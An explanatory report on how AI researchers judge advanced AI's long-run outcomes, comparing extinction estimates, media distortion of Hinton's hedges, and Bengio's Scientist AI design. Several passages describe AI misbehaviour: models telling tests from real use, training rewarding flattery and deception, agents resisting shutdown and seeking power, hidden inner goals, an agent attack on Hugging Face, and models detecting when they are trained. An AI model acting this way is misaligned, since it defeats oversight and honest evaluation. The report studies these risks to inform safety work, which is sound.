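# Hope and fear about advanced AI: how leading researchers judge its long-run outcome under deep uncertainty

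## The outcomes in dispute and what makes them uncertain

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, whatever its design. AI researchers and developers disagree about how it would affect humanity in the long run. Some expect it to end most disease and poverty, some think it could kill everyone, and others doubt that anything so dramatic will happen. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about this even though they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of work. Most people on every side admit that nobody knows how to calculate the odds.

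In this report, "advanced AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, as it does in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). AGI is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is roughly the definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that was drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

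Forecasts of advanced AI depend on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets now put AGI in the 2030s, so those dates are no longer much of a guide, but the 69-year gap still shows how much the wording matters. The arrival of AGI would not settle what happens next either, because a system could exist in a laboratory for years before it changed how most people live.

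Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The familiar small-scale failure is specification gaming, in which a system follows the literal wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. People can usually spot and correct this today, but one of the main disputes is whether they could do so with a system far more capable than they are.

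### The range of outcomes

Nearly everyone wants advanced AI to bring broad abundance, with cheap goods, fast science, cures for diseases that now kill people, and gains that reach most of the world. The evidence for this outcome so far is modest. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people already use AI to good effect in healthcare, research and education, though rates of use vary widely between countries. Even full success might have a downside. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do every meaningful activity better.

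AI might also bring only modest change. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or stop before 2030 because data or energy runs short. They leave it equally open that progress could continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A plateau would leave the world with a useful but fairly ordinary technology. Progress could later resume, however, so the long-run outcome would still be uncertain.

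The next possibility is concentrated power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company with AI that replaced them would need far less consent. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the worst outcomes, and the policy document *AI National Security Scenarios* lists global tyranny by a single unconstrained actor as a risk. Solving alignment does not remove this danger, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants would also obey a tyrant.

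People could also lose control gradually, without a coup or an AI system turning against them. Firms and governments would hand AI systems one decision after another because the systems decided faster or better, and because competitors had already done the same. Eventually, people might lack the skill or leverage to take those decisions back. Grey and Segerie class this as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI fits into society and can occur without any single system misbehaving.

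Extinction is at the far end of the range. In the usual accounts, either people use AI to make something like an engineered pathogen, or a misaligned system is capable enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. Some philosophers worry about futures worse than extinction, with suffering on an enormous scale, but these are a small part of the public debate.

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. An existential catastrophe is permanent. It means human extinction or a lasting, drastic loss of humanity's control or prospects, so it includes the irreversible forms of tyranny and gradual disempowerment, even if everyone survives.

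These outcomes are not neat rivals. Abundance could come first and tyranny later, or both could arrive together in different countries.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A life insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die this year, but not which ones. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique.

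Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. He did not count roulette as uncertain in his sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, which began two and a half years later, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. He wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know."

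Neither Keynes nor Knight thought that uncertainty excused anyone from deciding. Keynes observed that people must act, so they behave as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each weighted by its probability. Knight observed that a person who faces a single case expresses an opinion as a fraction and then feels about it as about any other odds. This explains why researchers can deny that anyone can calculate the chance of catastrophe and still quote a percentage. They are stating how strongly they believe it will happen, rather than a frequency.

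Knight also observed that a sensible person rarely treats a bet as wholly isolated, since other bets will follow. He made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life, where the comparison with ordinary gambling fails. Extinction would be such a loss for everybody at once, with no later chance to recover it.

Even under deep uncertainty, some views are better supported than others. In *Risk and uncertainty*, Dow (2019) reads Keynes as holding that measurable risk is the special case, that uncertainty comes in degrees, and that people can still find grounds for belief by weighing several lines of argument.

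The modern term for the hard cases is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces interact
- the probabilities to put on the model's variables
- how to value the possible outcomes

Failure on any one of these is enough to make a situation deeply uncertain. Their test case was sustainable development over a century, and Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, still recommends the approach for a rapidly changing world. The definition adds disagreement between people to Knight's and Keynes's accounts of uncertainty, so a situation can be deeply uncertain even if every participant feels sure, provided their views differ.

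### Why the outcome of advanced AI fits the definition

Building superintelligence has no precedent. There is no sample of civilisations that have done it, so researchers cannot group similar instances, as Knight describes, to estimate the odds of survival. Forecasters also have no track record to point to, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's chief weaknesses. After an existential catastrophe, no one would be in a position to apply what it showed.

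Researchers also disagree about how to model AI development, including whether present methods will scale to AGI, how fast capabilities would then grow, and how quickly the economy would absorb them. Sarma and colleagues found that better information often does not resolve these disagreements, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

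Part of the uncertainty comes from how modern AI models are built. Engineers run an optimisation process over enormous quantities of data and then examine the result, rather than assembling a model from parts they understand. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), developers have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision and not another, and observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results less reliable than they were.

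Even if everyone accepted the same model and the same odds, they would still have to decide what the outcomes were worth. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a treaty under which governments would stop activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly sign, they forgo medical, scientific, economic and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that stayed out. A patient with an illness that AI might cure in ten years could reasonably weigh those errors differently from someone whose main concern is for people not yet born.

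The last difficulty is that the outcome depends on what people do. A prediction about AI can change how companies, voters and governments behave, and their behaviour is a large part of what the forecaster was trying to predict. If a warning leads to precautions and no catastrophe follows, the safe outcome alone does not show whether the warning was mistaken or effective. Lempert and colleagues treat this dependence on human choices as a defining feature of the long term, since people who live in the future will make many of the decisions that shape it. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

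Researchers understand some of the inputs much better than the outcome. Sarma and colleagues find that trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware, have real predictive value. So a forecaster with good grounds for predicting the size of next year's models may have very weak grounds for predicting the fate of humanity, though both predictions often appear in the same interview.

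### Hope, optimism and expectation

People facing this much uncertainty tend to describe their outlook in the language of mood, and the words are easy to confuse. An expectation is a belief about what is likely, whether or not one wants it to happen. On the standard account, to hope for something is to desire it and believe it possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) traces this account to philosophers such as R. S. Downie and J. P. Day. Nearly all versions set no minimum probability, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. An optimist, by contrast, believes a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

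A researcher might put 20% on existential catastrophe, 30% on modest change and 50% on broad abundance. She wants abundance and thinks it possible, so she is hopeful. She is also an optimist, because she thinks the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. If she kept catastrophe at 20% but put 65% on modest change and 15% on abundance, she would still be hopeful but would no longer be an optimist.

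Her colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and is afraid. His fear is consistent with that estimate. He would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and a catastrophe from AI could affect eight billion people. Fear, like hope, requires only that the outcome be possible and that the person care about it. The two often occur together, and Seneca compared them to a prisoner and the guard chained to him.

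In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, he wrote that working with its many experts had "left me hopeful". He was hopeful about progress in understanding the risks, and he did not retract his earlier estimate in that passage.

The standard account, which defines hope as desire for an outcome plus belief that it is possible, faces a serious objection because two people can share the same desire and the same estimate, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Ariel Meirav, who pressed this objection in 2009, used the example of *The Shawshank Redemption*, in which two prisoners both long to escape and know that escape is barely possible, but only one lives in hope of it. Meirav proposed that the hopeful person also regards whatever outside force controls the result as good. For AI, that force would be largely the companies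 and governments in charge, and trust in them seems to separate many hopeful researchers from despairing ones who give similar estimates. But trust cannot fully explain hope, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people also hope under political conditions that they regard as unjust.

Moods about AI and the probabilities of its outcomes are poor evidence of each other. Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what we wish for seem probable, which is how hope turns into optimism without new evidence. Fear can inflate an estimate in the same way. William James asked what proof there was that error through hope is so much worse than error through fear, and neither camp in the AI debate has a good general answer.

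### P(doom) and the people who quote it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, named after the mathematical notation P(x) for the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where self-described rationalists discuss reasoning and AI. Insiders used it half-jokingly until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. Critics object that people use it with different outcomes, dates and assumed conditions in mind, and some regard the number mainly as a way to show that one belongs among people who take the danger seriously.

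The same few speakers appear in most of the coverage. Each has some stake in the matter, which is a reason to check their claims but not to reject them.

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor at Toronto, left Google in 2023; he has no AI product to defend, though his public role now rests largely on the warning.
- Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs and needs funders who think them necessary.
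- Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he warns about and gains customers and recruits from a reputation for caution.
- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose investors are paying for a very large and profitable future.
- Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and also Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that profits if AI does help to cure disease.
- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and his own research programme gains if he is right.
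- Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; donations to the one and sales of the other depend on alarm, though he held the view long before it had a large audience.

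## Working out what a public statement of hope or fear claims

Public statements about the future of AI usually leave out something a listener needs before agreeing or disagreeing. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, describes asking Hinton whether AI might really exterminate mankind. He replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that." His answer shows that he takes extinction seriously, but "a significant chance" could mean 3% or 40%, and he gave no date. Six questions help to work out what a remark like this claims, or at least which parts of the claim are missing.

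1. Which outcome does the speaker mean? "Catastrophe" might be extinction, a permanent loss of control or one very bad decade.
2. By what date? A 10% risk over ten years is far more alarming than the same risk over a century.
3. On what condition? The speaker may be assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, or that companies carry on as they are, or nothing at all.
4. On what basis? It could be a model with stated inputs, an argument or a gut feeling.
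5. How firmly does the speaker hold it? The basis does not settle this, since people hold some gut feelings very firmly. Ranges and words like "might" are better clues.
6. What request does it support? The speaker may want a ban, a new regulator, research money or simply attention. The request is no evidence about the odds, but it often explains why somebody chose to give a number at all.

If the speaker has not answered a question, the answer should stay blank. Readers tend to fill it in with their own assumptions, and then two people argue over a number that they take to refer to different events.

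### Hinton's change of view in 2023

Hinton is a good test case because he has described the same danger many times. He spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by changing the strength of the connections between simulated neurons, and he long assumed that they could not surpass the brain. New Statesman's *The men who made the future* (2023) reports that he told an audience in Cambridge why. The mathematical procedure behind his networks was decades old and fairly simple, and he had not expected it to outdo a brain that evolution had shaped over millions of years. He said he "suddenly" changed his mind, only a few months before the talk.

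Geoffrey Hinton attributed his new fear of AI to the latest large language models, especially GPT-4, in MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023). He also came to expect such AI sooner. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* quotes him as having once thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

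In 2023 Hinton changed his mind about how capable machines would become, and how soon. He was much vaguer about what would follow. His interviewer at MIT Technology Review wrote of a small but very real danger of "disaster", without defining the word or giving a probability. In Cambridge Hinton went as far as suggesting that humans may be "a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence", but that falls well short of expecting extinction. He also said that he still could not take the threat seriously "emotionally", so he felt less fear than his argument warranted.

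He also had little to ask for beyond attention. "I don't know what to do about it or which way to run," he told the same audience. Lazarus, who interviewed him for the Spectator that year, quotes him as saying there was no chance whatsoever of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped.

### The figures from 2024 and 2026

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he gave BBC Newsnight a figure of about 10% within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said such an estimate "doesn't seem an unreasonable" one and confirmed the phrasing. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

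Both percentages are for extinction, but over different periods, so they are not directly comparable. One way to compare them is to convert each to the constant yearly risk that would produce it. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. The total risk P is then 1 − (1 − r)^n, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For 10% over thirty years, r is 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35%.

| Stated risk | Constant yearly risk | Implied risk over ten years | Implied risk over thirty years |
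|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in thirty years (2024, low end) | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 20% in thirty years (2024, high end) | 0.74% | 7.2% | 20% |
| 10% in ten years (2026) | 1.05% | 10% | 27% |

On this reading, Hinton's estimate of the yearly risk rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3 in less than two years. He would also have to accept a 27% risk over thirty years, well above the top of his earlier range. He seems to have become much more afraid.

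Constant risk is a poor assumption for superintelligent AI. It suits a danger like a large asteroid, which is about as likely to arrive in one year as in the next. The risk of a superintelligent system killing people should be close to zero at first, because no such system exists yet, then high while people find out whether they can live with it. If they can, the risk should fall again.

Hinton seems to expect this dangerous period to come soon. In its account of his November 2026 interview with the Guardian, the Romanian news service Știrile ProTV reports that he said humanity will learn within the next decade, or sooner, whether it can manage the risks. If so, most of his thirty-year risk falls in the first ten years, and the two figures are nearly the same claim. For example, a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and a further 5% chance between then and 2054 would total 15%, the middle of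 the range he gave in 2024.

The wording from September is another reason for caution. Someone who calls an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" is judging that number rather than producing one, and might well say the same of 5% or 20%. A similar figure was already in the news that week, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton may have been answering a differently framed question, or he may have become more worried, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

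These statements also leave unclear what the estimate assumes people will do. Hinton told Kennedy that people could still do a lot to prevent extinction but were putting in far too little effort. His 10% could be the risk if they carry on like this, or the overall risk after allowing for the chance that they improve. Suppose he thought the risk was 18% on the present course and 2% with a serious effort, and gave a serious effort a 50% chance. His overall figure would be 10%, but he would think the risk on the present course was nearly twice that.

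### Where the number comes from and what it is for

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Huang is right that the number isn't based on any measurement, and Hinton agrees. International Business Times quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He argues that people have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, so they have no grounds for assuming that they will stay in charge. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 3% or 30%. It doesn't justify zero either, so the lack of a scientific basis counts just as much against a confident dismissal. The forecast was made in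 2024 and covers the next thirty years, so it cannot have failed already.

Hinton replied to Huang that he was not predicting anything specific. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, reporting on the same Guardian interview of October 2026, includes his explanation that the number is meant to convey a serious risk, even though nobody may know exactly how serious. So he is confident that the risk is serious, but not about the exact percentage. This weakens the arguments of some of his supporters as well as Huang's, because a number chosen to convey seriousness should not be used in calculations as if it were accurate to a few points. The same caution applies to the yearly rates worked out above.

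He added that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works as well at 1%, which suggests that his policy views don't depend much on the exact figure. It is also a little too simple, because a passenger can usually wait for the next bus, while a world that turns down advanced AI may give up cures and wealth that it cannot get another way.

His requests have changed much more than his numbers. He saw no chance of a pause in 2023, but by September 2026 he wanted governments to prohibit work on superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество* reports this, citing an interview with The Times. In October he joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment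 failures.

In November he proposed regulating AI more like medicines. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes his proposal for an authority like the American FDA, which would require companies to show with good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it.

Hinton's requests for a ban on superintelligence and for an FDA-style approval body rest on different parts of his case. The ban makes sense mainly as a response to the risk that humans lose control of AI or die out. The approval body could be worth having even without that risk, because ordinary misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons would justify it. A listener can therefore reject Hinton's 10% estimate entirely and still agree with him about the approval body.

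### Maternal instincts

Hinton's best-known hopeful statement is a proposal with no probability attached. In August 2025 he suggested that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". According to Fortune (2025), he reasoned that a superintelligent system would surpass people and have a strong desire to survive and gain control, so any plan that relies on people keeping control of it will stop working. The only case he could cite of a less intelligent being having power over a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and he compared people to the baby.

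He hopes that people will survive in the care of something stronger than themselves. This depends on a large condition, that somebody finds a way to instil the maternal instinct, and he asks researchers to look for one. His hope rests on a single analogy, which is not very secure. Evolution produced maternal care in animals whose young carry their genes, and AI developers have nothing equivalent to work with. Babies also grow up, whereas people would presumably never catch up with a superintelligence. The analogy does show that intelligence and concern for the weak can go together, but it offers little guidance on whether engineers could produce the combination on purpose.

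Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection helped start the modern boom in neural networks, called this the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted "human-centered" AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is mainly about which outcome to aim for, though she may also have been more hopeful than Hinton about keeping control. Hinton treats being well looked after as success, but in Li's view people who gave up their agency for it would have lost something they should keep.

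The term "existential catastrophe" covers a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so it could arguably include a world where machines look after contented humans as mothers look after babies. Hinton leaves that outcome out of his 10 to 20%. Someone who shared all his expectations but counted that outcome as doom might therefore give a much higher P(doom).

### How reports lose the hedges

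In the Guardian interview of November 2026, Hinton made several claims of different strength. He said that he was not a "doomer" and that AI could lead to a wonderful future. Tom's Guide also quotes him as saying of the technology that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

Tom's Guide quoted Hinton's whole sentence in its article but cut the first four words, "It might be that", from its headline, which made the claim sound certain. TechRadar kept the hedge in its headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV dropped the hedge and reported Hinton as saying that humanity would have been "better off" never developing AI. It quoted those two words accurately but attributed to him a claim he did not make. Știrile ProTV kept the hedge in Romanian.

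The missing words change how the rest of the interview reads. Hinton can consistently think AI *might* prove a mistake, deny being a doomer, and hope for a wonderful future. If he had flatly called AI a mistake, the denial would sound confused or insincere. Readers who saw only the shorter version could reasonably conclude that Hinton contradicts himself, because an editor cut the words that make his views consistent.

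He made some of his claims without hedging. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, and he thought the shock might make world leaders pay attention. According to Știrile ProTV, he meant something like a cyberattack that causes a large power cut, or a failure that stops the financial system for a week, although the word "Chernobyl" suggests mass death. He expected the world to recover.

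This is the most testable thing he said. It has a deadline, the end of 2027, and a fairly clear outcome, though he gave no probability and somebody would still have to decide how big a blackout counts. NDTV softened it by writing that AI "might" trigger the blackout, so news reports can add a hedge as well as remove one. TechRadar got the comparison wrong, reporting that Hinton likened the coming incident to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In the fuller Romanian account, he used Three Mile Island for an event that had already happened, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face that summer, and Chernobyl for the next step up.

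The bad outcome Hinton describes also varies between interviews. He told the Guardian that the alternative to a wonderful future was a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and "society being torn apart". He did not mention extinction in that passage, but when Kennedy asked him about it the same month, he said there was a significant chance of it. He may well hold both fears, but anyone who reads only one of the interviews will learn about only one of them.

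Hinton's remark about control is easy to read as more hopeful than it was. "My gut is that we're still in control," he said, adding that people might well be able to do something if they put in a big effort. He was expressing a gut feeling about the present and a conditional hope about the future. NDTV summarized him as being, on balance, hopeful that people can avert catastrophe. That is fair in the strict sense of hope, but "on balance" suggests odds that he did not give.

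Dates and numbers lose precision in the same way. Constantin gives the period for the 10 to 20% as "the coming decades", which could be twenty years or fifty. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), an interview broadcast a few weeks after Hinton gave that range, the presenter introduced him as saying that "there is a chance" AI could destroy humanity. Without the number, the claim is weak enough that even Yann LeCun could agree with it.

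The best way to check a quoted statement is to find the original interview and read the sentences on either side of the quotation. If the interview is unavailable, several reports together are better than one. The longest unbroken quotation is usually the safest guide to what the speaker said, and a phrase of two or three quoted words inside a reporter's sentence is the least safe. If the statement includes a number, it also helps to know whether the speaker or the interviewer proposed it.

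### Other people's figures

Applying the six questions suggests that Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are not all about the same claim, although International Business Times lists them together as "different numbers on the same claim". The table takes each figure as it is usually quoted. "Open" marks a question that can't be answered from the figure in that form, though the speaker may have answered it elsewhere.

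| | Alex Turner | Evan Hubinger | Dario Amodei | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yann LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | One in three | Above 10% | 10 to 25% | Near-certainty | Below 0.01% |
| When stated | October 2026 | September 2026 | Open | 2025 | Open |
| Which outcome | Open | AI kills all humans | "Civilizational catastrophe", with no definition | Everyone dies | Extinction, which he compares to an asteroid strike |
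| By what date | Within ten years | Within ten years | Open | Open | Open |
| On what condition | Open | Open | Open | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods | Open |
| On what basis | Open | Argument: nobody has a plan to align superintelligence, and self-improvement is arriving early | Open | Argument: developers cannot inspect or fix the goals of a trained system | Argument about the limits of today's models |
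| How firmly held | Open | Sure that the danger is real; no upper limit to the figure | A wide range | Very firmly; he declines to give a percentage | Very firmly, to judge by the number |
| What request | Open | None with the figure | Open | A halt to the training of superhuman AI | Open |

Turner, an alignment researcher, gives the highest of the three dated risk estimates, which include Hinton's. His "one in three within ten years" would be about 4% a year at a constant rate, nearly four times Hinton's, but it doesn't specify an outcome. Turner is far more worried than Hinton if he means extinction, but the two could hold almost the same view if he means any permanent loss of human control.

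Hubinger's statement is clearer, but readers can still mistake its time frame. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger called Coxon correct and then gave his own figure for "the next decade". Coxon's deadline is about four years away and Hubinger's is ten, so a reader who merges the posts would credit Hubinger with a much more urgent fear than he expressed. Hubinger also said that present chatbots carry a low risk of extinction and that he is concerned about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. His figure, "above 10%", has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

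Amodei's range of 10 to 25%, as stated here, has no date and no definition of "civilisational catastrophe". The term could mean a collapse from which people eventually recover, so his range could be compatible with a much lower estimate of extinction than Hinton's.

Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on somebody building superhuman AI, so comparing it with Hubinger's requires an estimate of how likely that is. If death is 99% certain once somebody builds it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody does so within ten years, the ten-year risk is roughly 50%, provided disaster follows quickly. If the chance of anybody building it is only 10%, the risk falls to about 10%, the same as Hinton's figure, though the two would still disagree about nearly everything else.

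LeCun's estimate is the lowest and requires the most confidence. It has no date, so it presumably covers all of the future. One way to reach 0.01% is to give superintelligence a 1% chance of ever existing and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does. Anyone less certain on one point has to be more certain on the other to reach the same figure. LeCun dismisses the higher percentages as gut feelings, and he has a real argument about what today's models cannot do. But those limits do not by themselves give a probability for every system anybody might build later, so his figure also depends on judgement.

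## Testing the reasons for hope

Hopeful researchers mostly rely on one of four claims. Some think developers can build advanced AI in a safer way, while others think today's methods will never produce it. Some expect its effects to spread slowly enough for society to cope. Others point to the benefits so far and to people's long record of adapting to new machines. Some of these claims conflict. For example, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years can't also take comfort in new technologies needing forty years to spread.

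### A system without goals of its own

Bengio's hope depends on a design he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for it without equations, roughly as follows.

1. The worst risks of losing control come from agents, meaning systems that plan and act to achieve goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gain power, and nobody knows how to specify a goal so well that this does no harm.
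3. A system can understand the world, including the agents in it, without having goals.
4. Such a system could do much of what people want from AI, especially in science, and could check the actions of agents that other people build.

Hinton would give a superintelligence a kind motive, in the form of maternal instincts, whereas Bengio wants to build AI without a motive. Such an AI would be like a weather model, which can give a 70% chance of rain but has no preference for sunshine.

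Bengio thinks today's language models pick up goals in two ways. First, they learn to predict text written by people who had goals, such as staying alive. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, which encourages flattery and deception when those earn higher ratings than the truth. Scientist AI would change both the data and the training.

The first change is to make the training text record who said what. Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim is false, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's LawZero. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and mathematical proofs enter the data as facts. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them. Scientist AI should learn that many people make the claim, and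 look for the reason they do.

The system's core, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true given a context x. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct answer as the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from some prior assumptions and updating them on all the training data. When the data record that somebody asserted X, the system must also estimate whether X is true, because its truth is one possible explanation for the assertion. Other explanations are that the speaker was mistaken or lying. A component called the Explainer generates such explanations, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

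The most important safety rule is that training must never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. If developers rewarded an AI system when its forecasts turned out to be right, it would have a similar incentive to make them come true. LawZero therefore wants to train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data, a requirement it calls consequence-invariance.

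The Predictor also checks its own answers before they go out. It estimates the chance of a specified harm if the user gets the answer, p₁, and the chance of the same harm if the user gets nothing, p₀. The surrounding software withholds the answer if

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the left-hand side would be about 3.7. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score even higher, at 4.6, because the formula measures relative change.

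The same check would work on another system's actions. An agent might propose to run a program or send a payment, and the software would block that action if the Predictor's estimate of the added risk were too high. Bengio hopes people will first use Scientist AI this way, since they could attach it to agents that already exist. Later he wants to build agents from the Predictor itself. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with him, gives an example of a question such an agent would rely on: how likely is this action to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe?

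### What the proof covers

A design can be safe in principle and still go wrong in training, so Bengio and his co-authors tried to put a limit on that risk. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

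To define R, they group possible Predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion instead, the limit would be 100%, which is uninformative.

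Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. A Predictor would have to understate the danger in many related cases to cause a major harm, and random errors would hardly ever produce that pattern. Training also does not reward harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

Much depends on C, because rarity before training is weak protection on its own. Almost no random neural network can translate French, yet training reliably produces one that can. Comparing only Predictors that meet the objective equally well solves part of this problem. But training could still favour the dangerous ones if the internal mechanisms that make good predictions also tend to pursue goals.

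The most serious technical objection to the design is that a network trained to predict well might develop an internal process that pursues a goal nobody gave it, which researchers call an inner optimiser. The authors reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or have to distort many risk estimates in a coordinated way, which would make the Predictor less accurate. They accept that beliefs the system cannot put into words might escape the check. The reply is plausible, but it is an argument about what training will probably do, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

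The proof also leaves out several familiar dangers: misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents built on top of the system. The authors describe what the conversion of training text must achieve but do not provide a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers about how the system's own predictions would affect the world "remains an open problem".

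There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero lists one experiment on its research page, and it tests ordinary language models rather than Scientist AI. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed one sentence, either by switching off some of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of them, Qwen3-32B, could also tell which kind of disturbance it was without any examples, and did so better when the disturbance was stronger. Developers sometimes switch off activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This strengthens Bengio's case against present methods but doesn't show that his alternative works.

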